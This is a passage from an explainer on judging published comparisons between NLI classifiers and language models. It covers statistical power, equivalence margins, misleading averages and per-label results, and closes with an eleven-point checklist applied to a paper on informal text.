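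A small test also exaggerates the gaps it detects. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis scored Grok 4.7 on 400 items. With that many items and a $d$ of 13%, the standard error is 1.8 points, so a measured gap must be at least 3.5 points to be significant. The test would detect a true gap of 2 points about one time in five, and each time the measured gap would be at least 75% too large. Card and colleagues estimated that fewer than half of the improvements claimed in a set of GLUE papers came from tests with an 80% chance of detecting them.

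### "No significant difference" isn't equality

If we compared the invented classifier with a second language model that got 1,770 items right, and the classifier alone got 125 items right while the model alone got 115, the gap would be 0.5 points and the p-value about 0.56. This doesn't show that the systems are equal, since a test with 50 items would also have found no significant difference.

To show that the systems perform equally well, the experimenter has to choose an equivalence margin in advance, the largest gap that wouldn't matter in practice. The systems count as equivalent if the 90% interval for the gap lies inside the margin. This is the same as passing two one-sided tests at 0.05, one against each end of the margin. In this example the 90% interval is −0.8 to 1.8 points, so the systems are equivalent with a 2-point margin but not with a 1-point margin.

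Many published ties fail this test. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Jev with language models as graders of text and couldn't separate the two in 16 of 21 comparisons. Only 6 of those 16 reached parity, and the intervals in the other 10 extended to gaps of 5.3 to 8.3 points. Šuppa and Kopčan used a stricter margin of 1 point and found parity on none of their 46 test sets.

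The equivalence margin also has to suit the benchmark. *NOLLI* (2026) tested whether models' scores on puzzles in English and Korean were equivalent, using a margin of 10 points. All 12 models passed, including four with statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points between the languages. On MNLI, where the best systems are within about four points of one another, nearly all of them would count as equivalent under a 10-point margin.

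Showing that two systems are equivalent within a small margin takes many items. If they differ on 13% of items and their true gap is zero, a 1-point margin requires about 11,000 items. If the true gap is half a point, the same margin requires about 32,000, more than any test set described so far. A developer who wants to replace a classifier with a language model may only need to show non-inferiority, meaning that the language model isn't worse by more than the margin. *AltRA-Test* (2026) found in simulations that this takes substantially fewer items than showing equivalence.

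### Averages that hide reversals

The way the average is calculated can change which model scores higher. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's results, the fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers score 87.8% on MNLI and 56.1% on ANLI, while GPT-4o scores 81.5% and 71.4%. The plain average of the two benchmarks puts GPT-4o ahead, 76.5% to 72.0%. Weighting each benchmark by its number of items, 9,815 for MNLI and 3,200 for ANLI, puts RoBERTa ahead, 80.0% to 79.0%. The two separate results are more useful because neither average describes a task that anyone has.

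An average across datasets can hide large differences on individual ones. In Piccolo and colleagues' tests, the three best prompted systems were on average about one point of macro-F1 behind an encoder trained on the same dataset, though the true gap could be 4 to 5 points. On single datasets, either side won by up to 22 points. The language models that Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned beat DeBERTa-large on average, but on SciTail DeBERTa-large scored 74.9%, ahead of Gemini at 73.4% and GPT-4o-mini at 72.6%. Command R scored 85.8%, so the average would have been little help to a developer choosing a model for science text.

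Results for each label can show why a system is behind. The invented 2,000 items might break down like this:

| Label | Items | Classifier right | Language model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 700 | 623 (89%) | 665 (95%) |
| Neutral | 650 | 585 (90%) | 488 (75%) |
| Contradiction | 650 | 572 (88%) | 587 (90%) |

The language model is ahead on entailment and contradiction, so its overall deficit comes entirely from neutral items. It probably answers "entailment" when a hypothesis is likely but not certain. Adding a rule for such cases to the prompt, chosen on development data, might close the gap. We would have less reason to expect a better prompt to help if the deficit were spread over all three labels.

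### A checklist for published comparisons

1. Question: do the conditions of the test match the claim (no labels, equal labels, unfamiliar text or a fixed budget)?
2. Opponent: is the losing system a strong example of its kind, with a similar amount of tuning?
3. Selection: did the researchers choose prompts and settings without using the test items?
4. Items: did both systems answer the same ones, and are there enough to detect the claimed gap?
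5. Labels: could a plausible number of wrong labels reverse the result?
6. Leaks: did anyone look for leaked items and giveaway words?
7. Test: is there an interval or a paired test for the gap itself, and not only for each score?
8. Repeats: are there several seeds and prompts, and a dated model version?
9. Corrections: does the threshold allow for the number of tests?
10. Ties: does a claim of parity have a margin?
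11. Breakdown: are there results for each dataset and each label?

*When Informal Text Breaks NLI* is a good paper to try this on because it claims both a win and a tie. It concludes that ELECTRA-small, when trained on altered text and given input with slang and emoji cleaned up, beats GPT-4o-mini on SNLI and matches it on MNLI.

The paper rightly tests all the systems on the same fixed sets of nearly 10,000 items and uses McNemar's test with a correction for the number of comparisons. On the original SNLI items, the repaired classifier leads by 1.3 points (p = 0.0008). The paper gives no interval for this gap, but the estimate that the two systems differ on 1,530 items implies one of about 0.6 to 2.1 points.

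A lead that small is also open to doubt on other points in the checklist. It amounts to 132 items, so it would disappear if 66 more labels moved towards GPT-4o-mini's answers than away from them. ChaosNLI's re-annotation changed about 370 majority labels on SNLI's development set. New labels could also widen the lead, since RoBERTa-large scored higher on SNLI's re-annotated items than it had before. GPT-4o-mini was tested with one prompt, which had no label definitions or examples, and a different wording could plausibly move its score by a point. The paper reports no repeated training runs, doesn't date the model version, and uses the validation sets both to compare the repairs and to report the final scores. It also doesn't check for leaked items or run its own hypothesis-only baseline, although SNLI's giveaway words help the system that trained on them.

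The seven-point lead on SNLI items that combine slang, emoji and fillers is too large for any of these problems to explain. The main weakness of this result is that the repairs used the same word lists as the alterations.

The paper bases its parity claim for MNLI on p-values above 0.24 and sets no equivalence margin. The gaps range from 0.6 points in ELECTRA's favour to 0.4 points in GPT-4o-mini's. If the two systems differ on about a quarter of the items, the 90% intervals extend to 1.4 points in ELECTRA's favour and 1.2 in GPT-4o-mini's. The claim would therefore hold with a margin of 2 points but not 1.

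The paper's conclusion also calls GPT-4o-mini "a frontier LLM", but it was a small, cheap model when OpenAI released it in 2024. The results support a narrower claim, that a very small trained classifier can match GPT-4o-mini with one prompt.
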